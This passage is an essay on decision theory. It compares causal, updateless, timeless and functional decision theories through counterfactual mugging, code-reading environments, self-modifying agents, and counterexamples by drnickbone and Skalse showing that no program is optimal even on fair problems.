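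A symmetric version of the game makes the reply stronger. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. A UDT agent always pays and comes out $9,900 ahead either way. A CDT agent sees the coin, reasons that its $100 can't affect Omega's prediction about the other side, refuses, and gets nothing. The UDT agent actually receives its gain here, so the objection that it makes a real sacrifice for an imaginary gain no longer applies. A defender of CDT can still correctly say that refusing would have left the agent with another $100, but an agent that would refuse on both sides never gets the $10,000.

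CDT can recommend paying in the original game if Omega predicts by running a simulation after tails. An agent that hears the request might then be the real agent after heads or the simulated one after tails. Suppose it thinks these equally likely and cares only about the real agent's money. Paying causes a gain of $10,000 if it is the simulated agent and costs $100 if it is the real one. The average is $4,950 again, so a CDT agent pays. This argument fails if the simulated agent cares only about itself, or if Omega predicts in some other way, such as by proving a theorem about the agent's code. UDT's proof covers these cases too, because the proof depends only on what the prediction responds to.

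Demski also rejects the idea that CDT and UDT simply answer different questions. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, like the parts of an animal, and thinks good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. CDT's advice does, because an agent that follows CDT would commit to paying before Omega copies it but refuse to pay afterwards.

UDT's reply seems right about which program does best. CDT's defence shows that a UDT agent will sometimes knowingly take a loss, but it doesn't identify any program with a higher expected payoff. The defence is more convincing as a warning about priors. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains that an updateless agent can still use future information, but it relies on its prior to decide whether the benefit of letting an action depend on that information outweighs the harm. An agent with a poor prior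 will decide badly, and will keep following that decision after the evidence has shown that the prior was poor.

The worst case is a situation missing from the prior. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent smaller than its world can't do that, and will sometimes have to think of new possibilities. When it does, the policy it worked out from its prior doesn't cover what it sees.

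## What happens when the environment rewards a particular algorithm?

No program is optimal across all environments that can read source code, because for every program there is an environment that rewards every program except that one. This result doesn't show that any program makes bad choices.

### The two $1000 offers

"Here have $1000 if you are a CDT agent" doesn't ask the agent to do anything. Someone inspects the source code and either hands over the money or doesn't. With the mirror-image offer added, the payments are:

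| Agent | Offer to CDT agents | Offer to UDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $1000 | $0 |
| UDT agent | $0 | $1000 |
| Program that looks up the CDT agent's answers in a table | $0 | $0 |

The lookup program gets nothing, although it takes the same actions as the CDT agent. Neither CDT nor UDT favors any option here, because a CDT agent that tries each action on its causal graph finds the same payoff every time, and a UDT agent finds that every policy has the same expected utility.

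A class with only one of these offers can still have an optimal program. Suppose the class contains the non-reading environments and the offer to CDT agents. A CDT agent is then optimal on the class, since no agent beats it in a non-reading environment and no agent gets more than $1000 from the offer. If we replace that offer with its mirror image, a UDT agent is optimal instead. If the class contains both offers, there may be no optimal program, depending on how carefully the inspectors check the source code. If they are careless, a program that contains the text of both algorithms might collect both payments.

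### Why no program is optimal

The general proof uses an inspector who only compares texts:

1. Take any program X.
2. Build an environment that stores a copy of X, compares it with the agent's source code character by character, and pays $1000 if it finds any difference.
3. X gets $0 in this environment.
4. Let Y be X with one extra comment, which is a line that programmers write for human readers and the computer skips. Y gets $1000.
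5. So Y does better than X in an environment of the class, and X is not optimal. Since X could be any program, no program is optimal.

X can have accurate beliefs about exactly which environment it is in and still get nothing. Randomising its output doesn't help either, because the inspector checks only the program's text. The prize can be as large as we like, so no program is guaranteed to come within, say, a million dollars of the best one in every environment. The inspector only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than predicting what a program will do.

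Versions of this argument recur in discussions of code-reading environments. In the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, dankane pointed out that a universe could check whether an agent is running program X and charge it $100 if so. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, KnaveOfAllTrades imagined a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a given algorithm before the algorithm can act. KnaveOfAllTrades concluded that failing in some world counts against a decision process only if another process doesn't "suffer analogously", and added that defining "analogously" may be an open problem. Every program has a proton-beam world that targets it, so by this standard the proof doesn't rank any program above another.

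### Same choices, different pay

X and Y have the same policy, but one gets $1000 and the other gets nothing, so we can't use the payment to judge which of them chooses better.

The optimality proof for UDT also fails here, because it assumes that a program's expected utility, EU(f), depends only on the program's policy f. X and Y have the same policy but their payoffs differ by $1000, so no such EU(f) exists. A UDT agent can still find the best policy, but another program with the same policy may earn more.

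In *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, Mitchell Porter suggests that Newcomb's problem sets up an artificial incentive to use something other than CDT. Porter compares this to an example from Yudkowsky's manuscript on TDT, in which a godlike being demands that the agent choose by "alphabetical decision theory" or face an evil outcome. The threat gives the agent a reason to adopt alphabetical decision theory, but doesn't make it a good theory.

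In another of Porter's own examples, however, an agent reasons much as CDT does but superstitiously believes that greed will be punished. The predictor predicts that the agent will take one box and fills it, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The godlike being and the $1000 offers, by contrast, reward only a particular way of reasoning.

### A dollar for prime source code

In a LessWrong exchange about how to model decision problems, one participant described an agent that gets a dollar if and only if its source code is prime when the digits that store it are read as one long number. The participant argued that this is not a decision theory problem. In their preferred model, the decision theory receives a description of the world and returns a strategy, and only the strategy goes back into the world. The prime problem can't be expressed in this model because the world has no access to the code.

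Another participant objected that real agents run inside the world they are trying to control, so the world does contain their code. Someone else saw no problem in the first place, arguing that the outcome is the same whatever the agent does and that an agent using a decision theory can correctly work this out.

These people disagree about whether a situation in which nothing the agent does matters counts as a decision problem, not about what the agent should do. Saying that it doesn't count seems reasonable as long as the agent's code is fixed, and many attempts to define a fair problem start from the same idea.

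But whoever writes the code does have a decision to make. A program of about 415 characters, read as a number, has about 1,000 digits, and roughly one in 2,300 numbers of that size is prime. A programmer who wants the dollar can keep changing a comment at the end of the program until the number is prime. This would take a computer little time and wouldn't change any of the agent's decisions.

### Rewriting for a price

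If an agent can edit its own code and is warned before anyone reads that code, it can choose which program will be read, just as its programmer could. Becoming a different program is then an action with advantages and disadvantages, like any other.

*Algorithm dependent problems with self modification* gives the example of a mother who offers to pay for her child's lunch if the child, who can self-modify, becomes repulsed enough by eating animals to turn vegetarian. She can tell when the child is lying, so pretending won't work. The child compares the total utility of changing with that of staying the same, and decides to keep eating meat and pay for lunch. The post suggests that people seldom face such offers because they can't easily change how they think or prove that they have done so. AI systems could do both, so they might, on rare occasions, face such offers.

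Suppose an inspector will pay $1,000 tomorrow to any agent whose code is CDT. A UDT agent learns this today and can turn itself into a CDT agent, but can never change back. Let q be the probability that it will later face Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who reads the code the agent has then.

- If it rewrites itself, it gets $1,000 from the inspector and, if it meets the predictor, another $1,000. This is worth $1,000 + $1,000q.
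- If it stays as it is, it gets nothing from the inspector and $1,000,000 if it meets the predictor. This is worth $1,000,000q.

Rewriting is better if $1,000 exceeds $999,000q, or when q is below about 0.001. The threshold is almost the same as in dankane's reversed version of Newcomb's problem because the same sums are at stake. In that problem, however, the UDT agent only had to change its policy. Here the inspector would turn it away even if it took both boxes in every Newcomb problem, because its code would still be UDT.

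If the agent can change back after collecting the money, q no longer matters and it should take the offer. A CDT agent with the opposite offer, $1,000 to become UDT, has no dilemma because it gains $1,000 now and another $999,000 if it meets the predictor.

Rewrites are harder to evaluate when they affect one another. A rewrite might change the part of the agent that decides on later rewrites, whereas becoming a vegetarian doesn't interfere with learning to enjoy skydiving. The post on the lunch offer proposes looking for the best class of algorithms for a given problem. Its author expects this to be manageable, but says we still lack anything like a decision theory for such cases.

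### The case for self-modifying CDT

dankane thought that CDT needs only the power to rewrite itself. A self-modifying CDT agent runs CDT but may replace its own program whenever it expects that to pay. According to dankane, it is provably optimal if its current beliefs are accurate and the universe can read its mind "but not its initial state", because it instantly turns itself into the best program for its situation. The comment gives no more of a proof than that, but one is easy to supply:

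1. At the start, nothing in the environment depends on the agent's code, because nobody has read it.
2. Installing program Y causes everything that follows from the agent's being Y, including how every later inspector or predictor treats it. The CDT agent therefore values "install Y" at the expected utility of being Y from now on.
3. It installs the program with the highest value.
4. Any rival agent is also running some program. That program was on the list, so the rival can't expect to do better.

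This proof is the same as the one for non-reading environments, except that the agent chooses whole programs instead of ordinary actions. It covers far more cases than the original. A self-modifying CDT agent that expects the offer to UDT agents rewrites itself as a UDT agent in time to receive the payment. If an environment pays everyone except self-modifying CDT agents, the agent changes its source code by adding a comment before the environment reads it. The agent also solves the absent-minded driver's problem, because while still in the bar it can install a program that continues with probability 2/3 at each exit.

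The rewrite must be free and immediate, and a best program must exist. If an inspector pays $1000 × (1 − 1/n) for a program of n characters, there is no best program, because a longer one always earns more.

dankane saw another advantage over UDT, which is that we can work out what a self-modifying CDT agent would do in a given situation without first specifying a prior. But to choose which program to install, the agent has to weigh up every problem it might meet later, so its beliefs at the moment of rewriting do the job that the prior does for UDT.

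Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a scenario called Newcomb's Revenge, with the usual two boxes. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and has left it empty otherwise. Everyone should take both boxes in this scenario. When they do, agents that would take one box in the original get $1,000, and agents that would take both get $1,001,000.

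Suppose a self-modifying CDT agent expects to face the original Newcomb problem with probability q and Newcomb's Revenge otherwise, and that both predictors are perfect and will read its code after any rewrite. Rewriting itself to one-box in the original problem gains the agent $999,000 if it faces that problem and loses it $1,000,000 if it faces Newcomb's Revenge, so the rewrite raises its expected payoff only if q exceeds a threshold just above one half. Schwarz doesn't find either problem more far-fetched than the other, and says we can't tell which disposition is better without more information about the world.

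A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that vengeful demons are rare, but people judge each other's characters all the time and reward those they trust, which resembles the original problem. That is probably right about ordinary life. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs that make Newcomb's problem a puzzle.

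It is also debatable whether the optimality should be credited to CDT. On Schwarz's account, an agent that binds itself to take one box is carrying out a plan like an automaton when the boxes appear, not making a decision. CDT recommended the rewrite but never recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist can accept this. A commenter on *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* credits Eric Barnes with taking much the same position in 1997, that taking both boxes is the rational act but rational agents will usually take one because they have rationally acquired the disposition to one-box.

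### Predictions made before the rewrite

The condition that nobody has read the initial code is a demanding one. Suppose a CDT agent gets the chance to rewrite itself at 7 pm and will choose its boxes at 9 pm. It doesn't know whether its predictor read its code at 6 pm or will read it at 8 pm, but it will find out before it chooses. At 7 pm, it evaluates the programs it could install as follows, where p is the probability that a predictor who came at 6 pm filled the box:

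| When the predictor reads the code | Install one-boxing | Install two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pm | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 pm | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

The rewrite causes the 8 pm prediction but not the 6 pm one, so the agent installs a program that takes one box if the predictor came after 7 pm and both if she came before. The name for this kind of successor comes from Arbital's *Son of CDT*.

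If the 6 pm predictor is good enough, she foresees the rewrite, including the clause about the time, and leaves the box empty. The agent then gets $1,000, whereas an agent that had run UDT from the start would have got $1,000,000.

The agent could install plain UDT and do well against both predictors, but it adds the clause because CDT holds the 6 pm prediction fixed and so values the clause at $1,000. Suppose instead that the agent can't write the clause and must either stay as it is or become plain UDT. Becoming UDT gains $999,000 if the predictor comes at 8 pm and costs $1,000 if she came at 6 pm, so the agent switches unless it thinks the earlier time is more than 999 times as likely. A perfect predictor at 6 pm foresees the switch and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 and is better off for having fewer programs to choose from.

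The outcome depends on when the predictor copied the code, as it does with Omega's copy in counterfactual mugging. If she copied it at 6 pm, the agent still takes both boxes, even if she didn't run the copy until 8:30 pm. Soares pointed out this weakness under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. A CDT agent would precommit for the future, but it can't "retrocommit", so anyone with a copy of its original code can put it in a Newcomb-like problem that began in its past. Soares added that this would allow blackmail in certain exotic cases. dankane replied that threats based on a simulation of the agent's old self wouldn't change what it does now, so the copy would only let people laugh at it for having started out with the wrong code. But one_forward pointed out that an agent that ignores a threat may still be punished.

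dankane's more general defence was that UDT wins these cases because the scenario favours it before the game has even started. That describes the $1000 offers well. It doesn't fit the 6 pm predictor, who fills the box for any agent that will take only that box at 9 pm, whatever code it had at 6 pm and whatever code it has now. She reads behaviour, and the optimality proof for UDT covers her. So self-modifying CDT is not optimal on the class of behaviour-reading environments, although it can handle many code-reading environments that defeat an agent unable to rewrite itself.

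An agent could avoid the problem by rewriting itself as soon as it first runs, but someone may have read its design before then, or it may not think of predictors until it meets one. One commenter on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* wrote that a motive for developing TDT and UDT was that an agent doesn't necessarily get a chance to modify itself beforehand.

### Red and blue clones

dankane also thought that self-modifying CDT could beat UDT in a game that doesn't depend on anyone's code. Someone clones the agent, paints one clone red and the other blue, gives the red clone $1,000,000 and fines the blue clone $1,000,000. A UDT agent has an expected gain of zero. A self-modifying CDT agent can install a program that wipes its own hard drive if it finds itself painted blue, and turns back into self-modifying CDT if it finds itself painted red. It therefore never has to play as the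 blue clone.

Someone in the thread replied that dankane had compared a CDT agent that can rewrite itself with a UDT agent that can't. The ability to rewrite accounts for the entire difference in their results, and it seems separate from the choice of decision theory.

This reply is right. Wiping the drive is an action, and if it is available, a UDT agent can include it in its policy for the case where it is painted blue. Whether it should depends on what it values. If it cares about the total money that surviving clones hold, wiping the blue clone raises the total from zero to $1,000,000. If the clone's owner then has to pay the fine and the agent cares about the owner's money, wiping achieves nothing. An agent that minds being erased may prefer to pay. A CDT agent with the same values faces the same trade-offs.

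When both agents can rewrite themselves, UDT's optimality result covers more environments than self-modifying CDT's. Suppose that rewriting is free and immediate, that both agents begin with the same accurate beliefs, and that the environment may respond in any way to the code it finds after the start. Both agents are optimal if nothing depends on the initial program, since UDT can install the same program as self-modifying CDT. If a predictor has foreseen the agent's behaviour from its initial program, as the 6 pm predictor did, only UDT remains optimal. Neither is guaranteed to be optimal if the environment rewards a particular initial text. For example, an inspector who pays only agents that began as CDT will pay the self-modifying CDT agent but not the UDT agent, which can't change its initial program by rewriting itself later.

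### A theory that is optimal by definition

dankane suggested that if initial code matters so much, UDT's supporters should find out which decision theories exist only in universes that favour them, and adopt one of those. dankane then proposed, tongue in cheek, a "more optimal" theory called Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT). Given a prior, ADT is whichever decision theory D maximises the expected lifetime utility of all agents that use D. Its users provably do better than anyone else, but dankane admitted to having no idea what ADT does in any situation.

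Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* says that Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. ADT is a joke, but it applies that standard literally to the decision theory itself, including whatever luck or favouritism comes with the theory.

The definition doesn't specify whether to add up the users' utilities or average them. If we add them up, a mediocre theory could rank first just because it has billions of contented users. Averaging them might instead favor a theory whose only user inherited a fortune, even though adopting that theory wouldn't make another agent rich.

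UDT is also defined as a maximum, but it gives the agent a procedure for choosing an action, which is to search through policies. An agent trying to follow ADT would have to search through decision theories instead. Suppose it finds D and from then on does exactly what D recommends. It now has D's policy, but its source code is still a program that searches for the best theory and copies its answers, so an environment that rewards only agents whose code is D will not reward it.

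## Does it help to count only fair problems?

We have good reason to ignore the $1000 offers as unfair, because no choice an agent makes can win or lose that money. But some problems meet the usual definitions of fairness and still leave agents that follow one theory worse off than agents that follow its rivals. Anyone can build such a problem for any program, so no program is optimal across all fair problems either.

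### What may a fair problem respond to?

In his manuscript on TDT, Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. That is hard to apply without first agreeing on which agents are rational, so he looks at what the outcome depends on:

- In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except the actions it has already taken.
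- In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on the sort of choice the agent makes, so a predictor can respond before the agent acts.

Action-determined problems roughly correspond to non-reading environments, and decision-determined problems to behaviour-reading ones. The palm surgery is action-determined. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, and the $1000 offers are neither. Yudkowsky counts decision-determined problems as fair. He imagines an agent, Gloria, who knows what each choice leads to and always makes the best one. She never does worse than anyone else on these problems, for the same reason that UDT is optimal when the environment reads only behaviour.

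Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on how it works, including what would happen in cases that haven't occurred. Suppose nearly everyone takes vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who take vaccine B are ill for a month. So far, people who made the same choice have had the same result. But vaccine B might cause only a day's illness in people with a different genotype, none of whom has taken it. If so, the outcome depends on genes as well as choices, and the problem isn't decision-determined.

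Yudkowsky also requires that the outcome depend only on choices the agent definitely faces at some point. Read literally, this requirement excludes counterfactual mugging, because if the coin lands tails, the agent never receives Omega's request, yet Omega pays according to how the agent would have answered it.

Some causal decision theorists would exclude more. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981), who argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. Yudkowsky replies with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in a desert and will spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue him only if she expects him to pay her $100 afterwards. She wants to make a profit, so she has to predict what he will do. She doesn't care how he reasons and has nothing against rational people. People treat each other according to such predictions all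 the time, so a definition of fairness that excluded problems involving them would exclude much of ordinary life.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The quoted phrase allows Newcomb's problem but excludes Newcomb's Revenge and dankane's reversed offer, which pay agents for what they would do in some other problem.

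Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of TDT and UDT. An FDT agent evaluates each option by supposing that its decision procedure returns that option wherever the procedure runs. They accept that no theory wins in every setting, but say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They add that nobody has yet defined fairness satisfactorily.

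Even an informal definition of fairness answers some objections. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes a critic who observes that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, and that a government could torture everyone who believes in it. The government would torture believers whatever FDT recommended, so that problem isn't fair.

### Two problems built around TDT

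*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), by the LessWrong user drnickbone, starts with an openly unfair problem called Discrimination. Omega offers the usual two boxes, but leaves the opaque one empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT. Otherwise it puts in $1,000,000. Every agent should take both boxes, which gives a TDT agent $1,000 and any other agent $1,001,000.

drnickbone then describes a two-box problem in which Omega doesn't examine the agent at all. Omega announces that, before the agent arrived, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only the opaque box, Omega put $1,000,000 in it, and if the simulated agent took both, Omega left it empty. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual.

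A TDT agent treats its choice as also fixing the simulated agent's choice, so it expects $1,000,000 for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both. It takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. So can any other agent whose choice isn't linked to the simulation. The gap grows with the amount in the transparent box, which could be as much as $1,000,000. The CDT agent would then get twice as much as the TDT agent.

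Both agents face identical boxes, and any two agents that take the same boxes get the same money. This Omega could fill the boxes without knowing who will choose, whereas Newcomb's predictor has to study that person.

drnickbone's ten-box problem makes the loss much larger. One of ten boxes contains $1,000,000, and an agent may take only one box. Omega has worked out how likely a simulated TDT agent is to take each box, and has put the money in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

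Ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be more than 10%, so a TDT agent can't win more than 10% of the time. It reaches 10% by choosing a box at random, with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, and Omega puts the money in box 1. Any other agent that can work this out takes box 1 and wins every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent would win only one time in a thousand.

Some readers asked what Omega tells the simulated agent. If the simulated agent hears the same announcement, then either Omega is lying to it or there was an earlier simulation, and so on without end. Omega can avoid this by stating a rule that is true whether the listener is real or simulated. For example, it could say that the box holds $1,000,000 if and only if the TDT program returns "one box" when given this description.

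UDT has the same trouble. *Identity and quining in UDT* uses the name "anti-Newcomb problem" for the two-box problem in which the simulated agent uses UDT. A UDT agent facing this problem recognizes its own program in the simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a rival takes both and gets $1,001,000.

### Does a trivial difference rescue the agent?

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined "TDT-prime", which differs from TDT only in some irrelevant way that stops it from being a duplicate of the simulated agent. TDT-prime could take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

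Another commenter illustrated this with two TDT programs that are identical except for a comment in the source code, which names one Alice and the other Bob. Omega simulates Alice and shows everyone the code it used. When Alice is the real agent, she sees an exact copy of her own code and takes one box. When Bob is the real agent, he sees that the comment is different. He knows that the simulated Alice saw an exact copy of her own code and so took one box. Because his situation differs from hers, he can take both boxes without changing what she did.

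If a different comment in the code is enough for Bob to treat Alice's choice as separate from his, he might betray her in a prisoner's dilemma, and TDT agents would end up cooperating only with exact duplicates. The commenter replied that the agents' situations match in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent sees a program identical to its own except for a comment, so they reason the same way and both cooperate. Their situations differ in the two-box problem, because Alice sees an exact copy of her program and Bob sees a copy of his with a different comment.

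That answer seems sound, but it doesn't produce an optimal program. Alice still gets $1,000 less than Bob when Omega simulates her, and the positions are reversed when Omega simulates Bob. Omega can also reveal only that it simulates some TDT agent, without showing the code. Bob then can't tell whether he is the one in the simulation, so he takes one box as well.

### A losing problem for every theory

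Not every theory can be beaten in the two-box problem. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. CDT is unbeaten here only because its simulated choice keeps the opaque box empty for everyone.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a construction that covers every theory. Call the theory XDT. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all this. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one action, which leaves three cases:

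| What XDT permits | Opaque box | An XDT agent gets | The best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − p) on average | $1,000 |

In the last row, p is the probability that the agent takes the opaque box. If XDT permits only one of the boxes, an agent following a rival theory that recommends the other gets $1,000 more. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a rival agent that always takes the transparent box gets more than any XDT agent that sometimes takes the opaque box. An XDT agent can match the rival only by always taking the transparent box, which XDT permits but doesn't require.

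Adding an exception to XDT for this one problem, telling the agent to take whichever box the original XDT wouldn't, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the patched theory is a new theory with a new problem of its own. Commenters on drnickbone's post compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and that adding the statement as an axiom leaves another one unprovable. Specifying the agent's prior doesn't help either, because if a theory's advice depends on the prior, Skalse makes the box depend on what the theory permits for an agent with that prior.

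Skalse's problem passes even the strictest of the fairness tests above. The box-filler only has to compute what XDT permits, without needing to predict the agent or know which theory it follows, so the outcome depends only on which box the agent takes. Skalse points out that this removes a standard defence of CDT. A causal decision theorist can say that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has given them better options, but in Skalse's problem everyone has the same options.

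### UDT and CDT in their own versions

Suppose the theory built into the problem is UDT. A UDT agent compares the possible policies:

- If UDT takes the transparent box, the agent gets $1,000.
- If UDT takes the opaque box, that box is empty and the agent gets nothing.
- If UDT takes the opaque box with probability p, that box is still empty, and the agent gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average.

The UDT agent takes the transparent box. A CDT agent deduces this, infers that the opaque box contains $2,000, and takes the opaque box. The UDT agent has made the best choice for UDT agents, but the CDT agent still gets twice as much.

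If the theory is CDT instead, the agent has trouble settling on a box. Let q be its probability that the opaque box is full. The opaque box is worth $2,000q in expectation and the transparent box is worth $1,000, so the agent prefers the opaque box if q is more than 1/2. If it expects to take the transparent box, it concludes that CDT permits only that box and that the opaque one is therefore full, so it prefers the opaque one. If it expects to take the opaque box, it concludes that this box is empty, so it prefers the transparent one.

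CDT has a similar difficulty in Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. Whichever city the man expects to choose, CDT recommends the other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and fleeing to Aleppo costs him $1,000. Joyce (2012) proposed that he settle into uncertainty in which neither option looks better, which happens when he gives himself a 50.05% chance of staying in Damascus.

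Joyce's solution isn't available in Skalse's problem. If the CDT agent has any chance of taking the opaque box, that box is empty and the transparent one is strictly better. If it has no chance of taking the opaque box, that box is full and strictly better. No mixture is stable, so the agent needs some rule for ending its deliberation, such as stopping after it has changed its mind a fixed number of times. Once that rule is in the program, one of the rows in the table applies. If the program takes the transparent box, it gets $1,000 and a rival can get $2,000. If it takes the opaque box, it gets nothing and a rival can get $1,000. A UDT agent can be that rival, since it only has to run the CDT program and take the other box.

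### What happens to the earlier proof?

In all of these problems, the environment contains a hard-coded theory. Omega simulates TDT and Skalse's box-filler consults XDT, whoever the actual agent is. Nothing in these environments reads the agent's code or predicts its behaviour, so they are non-reading by definition. Yet CDT and UDT were supposed to be provably optimal in non-reading environments.

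The assumption that fails is that the agent has the correct probabilities. In the UDT version of Skalse's problem, the opaque box contains $2,000, so the correct probability that it is full is 1, and an agent that used this figure would take it. A UDT agent can't use the figure to compare the boxes, because when it supposes that it takes the opaque box, it also has to suppose that UDT permits this, in which case the box is empty. The probability that the box is full is therefore 1 under one of the agent's policies and 0 under the other, even though the environment never reads the agent's source code.

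A CDT agent facing the CDT version does evaluate both boxes using a single probability, q, that the opaque box is full, but no value of q stays correct once the agent acts on it. If q is above 1/2, the agent takes the opaque box, which is therefore empty. If q is below 1/2, it takes the transparent box, so the opaque box is full. If q is exactly 1/2, CDT permits either box, so the opaque box is again empty.

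So the proof works only if the agent can know the correct probabilities before it chooses, and if they stay the same as it considers each option. This is a stronger condition than having accurate beliefs about its surroundings. Such probabilities may not exist in an environment that contains a copy of the agent's own program.

Gloria runs into the same difficulty if someone builds Skalse's problem around her. If she believes that the opaque box pays $2,000, she will take it, and it will be empty. If she believes that it pays nothing, she will take the transparent box, and the opaque one will contain $2,000. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can beat her assumes that she knows what each choice pays, which is impossible in this problem.

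The proof can be repaired by adding the condition that nothing in the environment depends on what the agent's own program would return. But whether an environment meets this condition depends on the agent. The UDT version of Skalse's problem meets it for a CDT agent but not for a UDT agent. The repaired theorem therefore no longer covers a single class of environments on which we can compare all agents.

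### Does hidden randomness help?

Sometimes an agent can protect itself by randomising. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. If Fiona's behaviour is predictable, she always loses, while other agents can work out what the copy will do and avoid it. But if there are two actions, and Fiona and her copy each choose by tossing their own coin, which nobody can predict, then Fiona matches the copy and loses half the time, and no other agent can do better.

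A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought cases like this come up all the time. If a thief can guess the combination you would choose for a safe, or guards can guess your escape route, you should choose at random.

This doesn't help in the ten-box problem, where Omega places the money based on the simulated agent's probabilities, not on any particular choice. Another commenter therefore suggested requiring Omega to run the simulation many times and count the results. Chance would then decide which box came up least often, and nobody could be sure where the money was. Someone replied that Omega could treat the boxes as tied unless a billion runs showed a significant difference. The money would go back into box 1, and the TDT agent could gain only a little by favouring that box too slightly for Omega to notice. Omega could also try to prove from the code that the probabilities are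 equal, though this might be difficult if the program uses its random bits in a complicated way.

We can weaken Skalse's problem in the same way. Suppose the box-filler runs the theory once, with random bits that nobody else can see, and leaves the opaque box empty only if the theory takes it on that run. A UDT agent that takes the opaque box with probability p now finds it full with probability 1 − p. Its average payoff is

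$1,000(1 − p) + $2,000p(1 − p) = $1,000(1 − p)(1 + 2p),

which has a maximum of $1,125 at p = 1/4. A rival that always takes the opaque box gets $2,000 × 3/4 = $1,500. Hidden randomness has reduced the UDT agent's disadvantage from $1,000 to $375, but hasn't removed it.

It removes the disadvantage entirely for CDT. A CDT agent is now stable when it takes each box half the time, because the opaque box is then worth $1,000, the same as the transparent one. It averages $1,000, as does every other agent, whichever box it takes. CDT is therefore unbeaten in its own version, unlike UDT, even though a UDT agent earns $125 more in its version than a CDT agent does in CDT's. Being unbeaten can be a dubious achievement if the environment contains a copy of the agent, because the agent can go unbeaten by making a choice that leaves less for everyone else.

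### Can a narrower definition exclude these problems?

A commenter on drnickbone's post suggested calling a problem unfair if it involves simulating a particular decision theory, but noted that an environment can contain a calculation equivalent to TDT without the name "TDT" appearing anywhere. No general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same outputs, so there may be no way to check whether a problem breaks the rule.

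The rule would also exclude situations that a decision theory ought to handle. One commenter imagined an off-the-shelf share-trading program, with thousands of near-identical copies already running when a new one starts. The other copies affect prices, and the new one will do badly if it can't predict them from its own reasoning. Nobody set up this market to punish the program, but a different program that can predict the copies may well make more money than they do.

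A problem can also put a theory at a disadvantage without singling it out. In another version of the two-box problem, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. The simulated TDT agent takes one box and the simulated CDT agent takes both, so the opaque box is full half the time. A real TDT agent takes only the opaque box and averages $500,000, while a real CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

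Even so, the TDT agent makes the better choice. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would always be empty and both agents would get $1,000. A commenter who compared all the combinations concluded that CDT makes a mistake here, which happens to cost CDT agents less than it costs TDT agents. If CDT recommended taking only the opaque box, its users would average $1,000,000, $499,000 more than they get now.

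Another commenter proposed calling a problem fair if, for every option, the agent gets the same result whether it chooses that option by reasoning or by tossing a coin that Omega can predict just as well. This would exclude the UDT version of Skalse's problem, where an agent that took the opaque box because of a coin toss would get $2,000, but an agent that took it because UDT recommended it would get nothing. The commenter soon saw that the test fails in a prisoner's dilemma if the other player's choice depends on whether you are predicting that player, because a coin toss doesn't predict anyone. The test would therefore exclude some problems that TDT was meant to solve.

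Yudkowsky and Soares suggest changing the comparison instead of the class. In the game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, they would not compare her with Carl, their CDT agent. They would compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. For drnickbone's two-box problem, this gives:

| Agent Omega simulates | TDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
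| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If we compare agents within a row, CDT wins by $1,000 in the first row and ties in the second. If we compare each agent in its own version, TDT wins by $999,000. The second comparison seems closer to what people want to know when they ask which theory gives better advice, because each agent gets the results of following its own theory. But it requires a way to translate a problem about one theory into the corresponding problem about another. That is easy here because we only have to replace one name. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to do this in a principled way for every problem, or whether a corresponding problem always exists.

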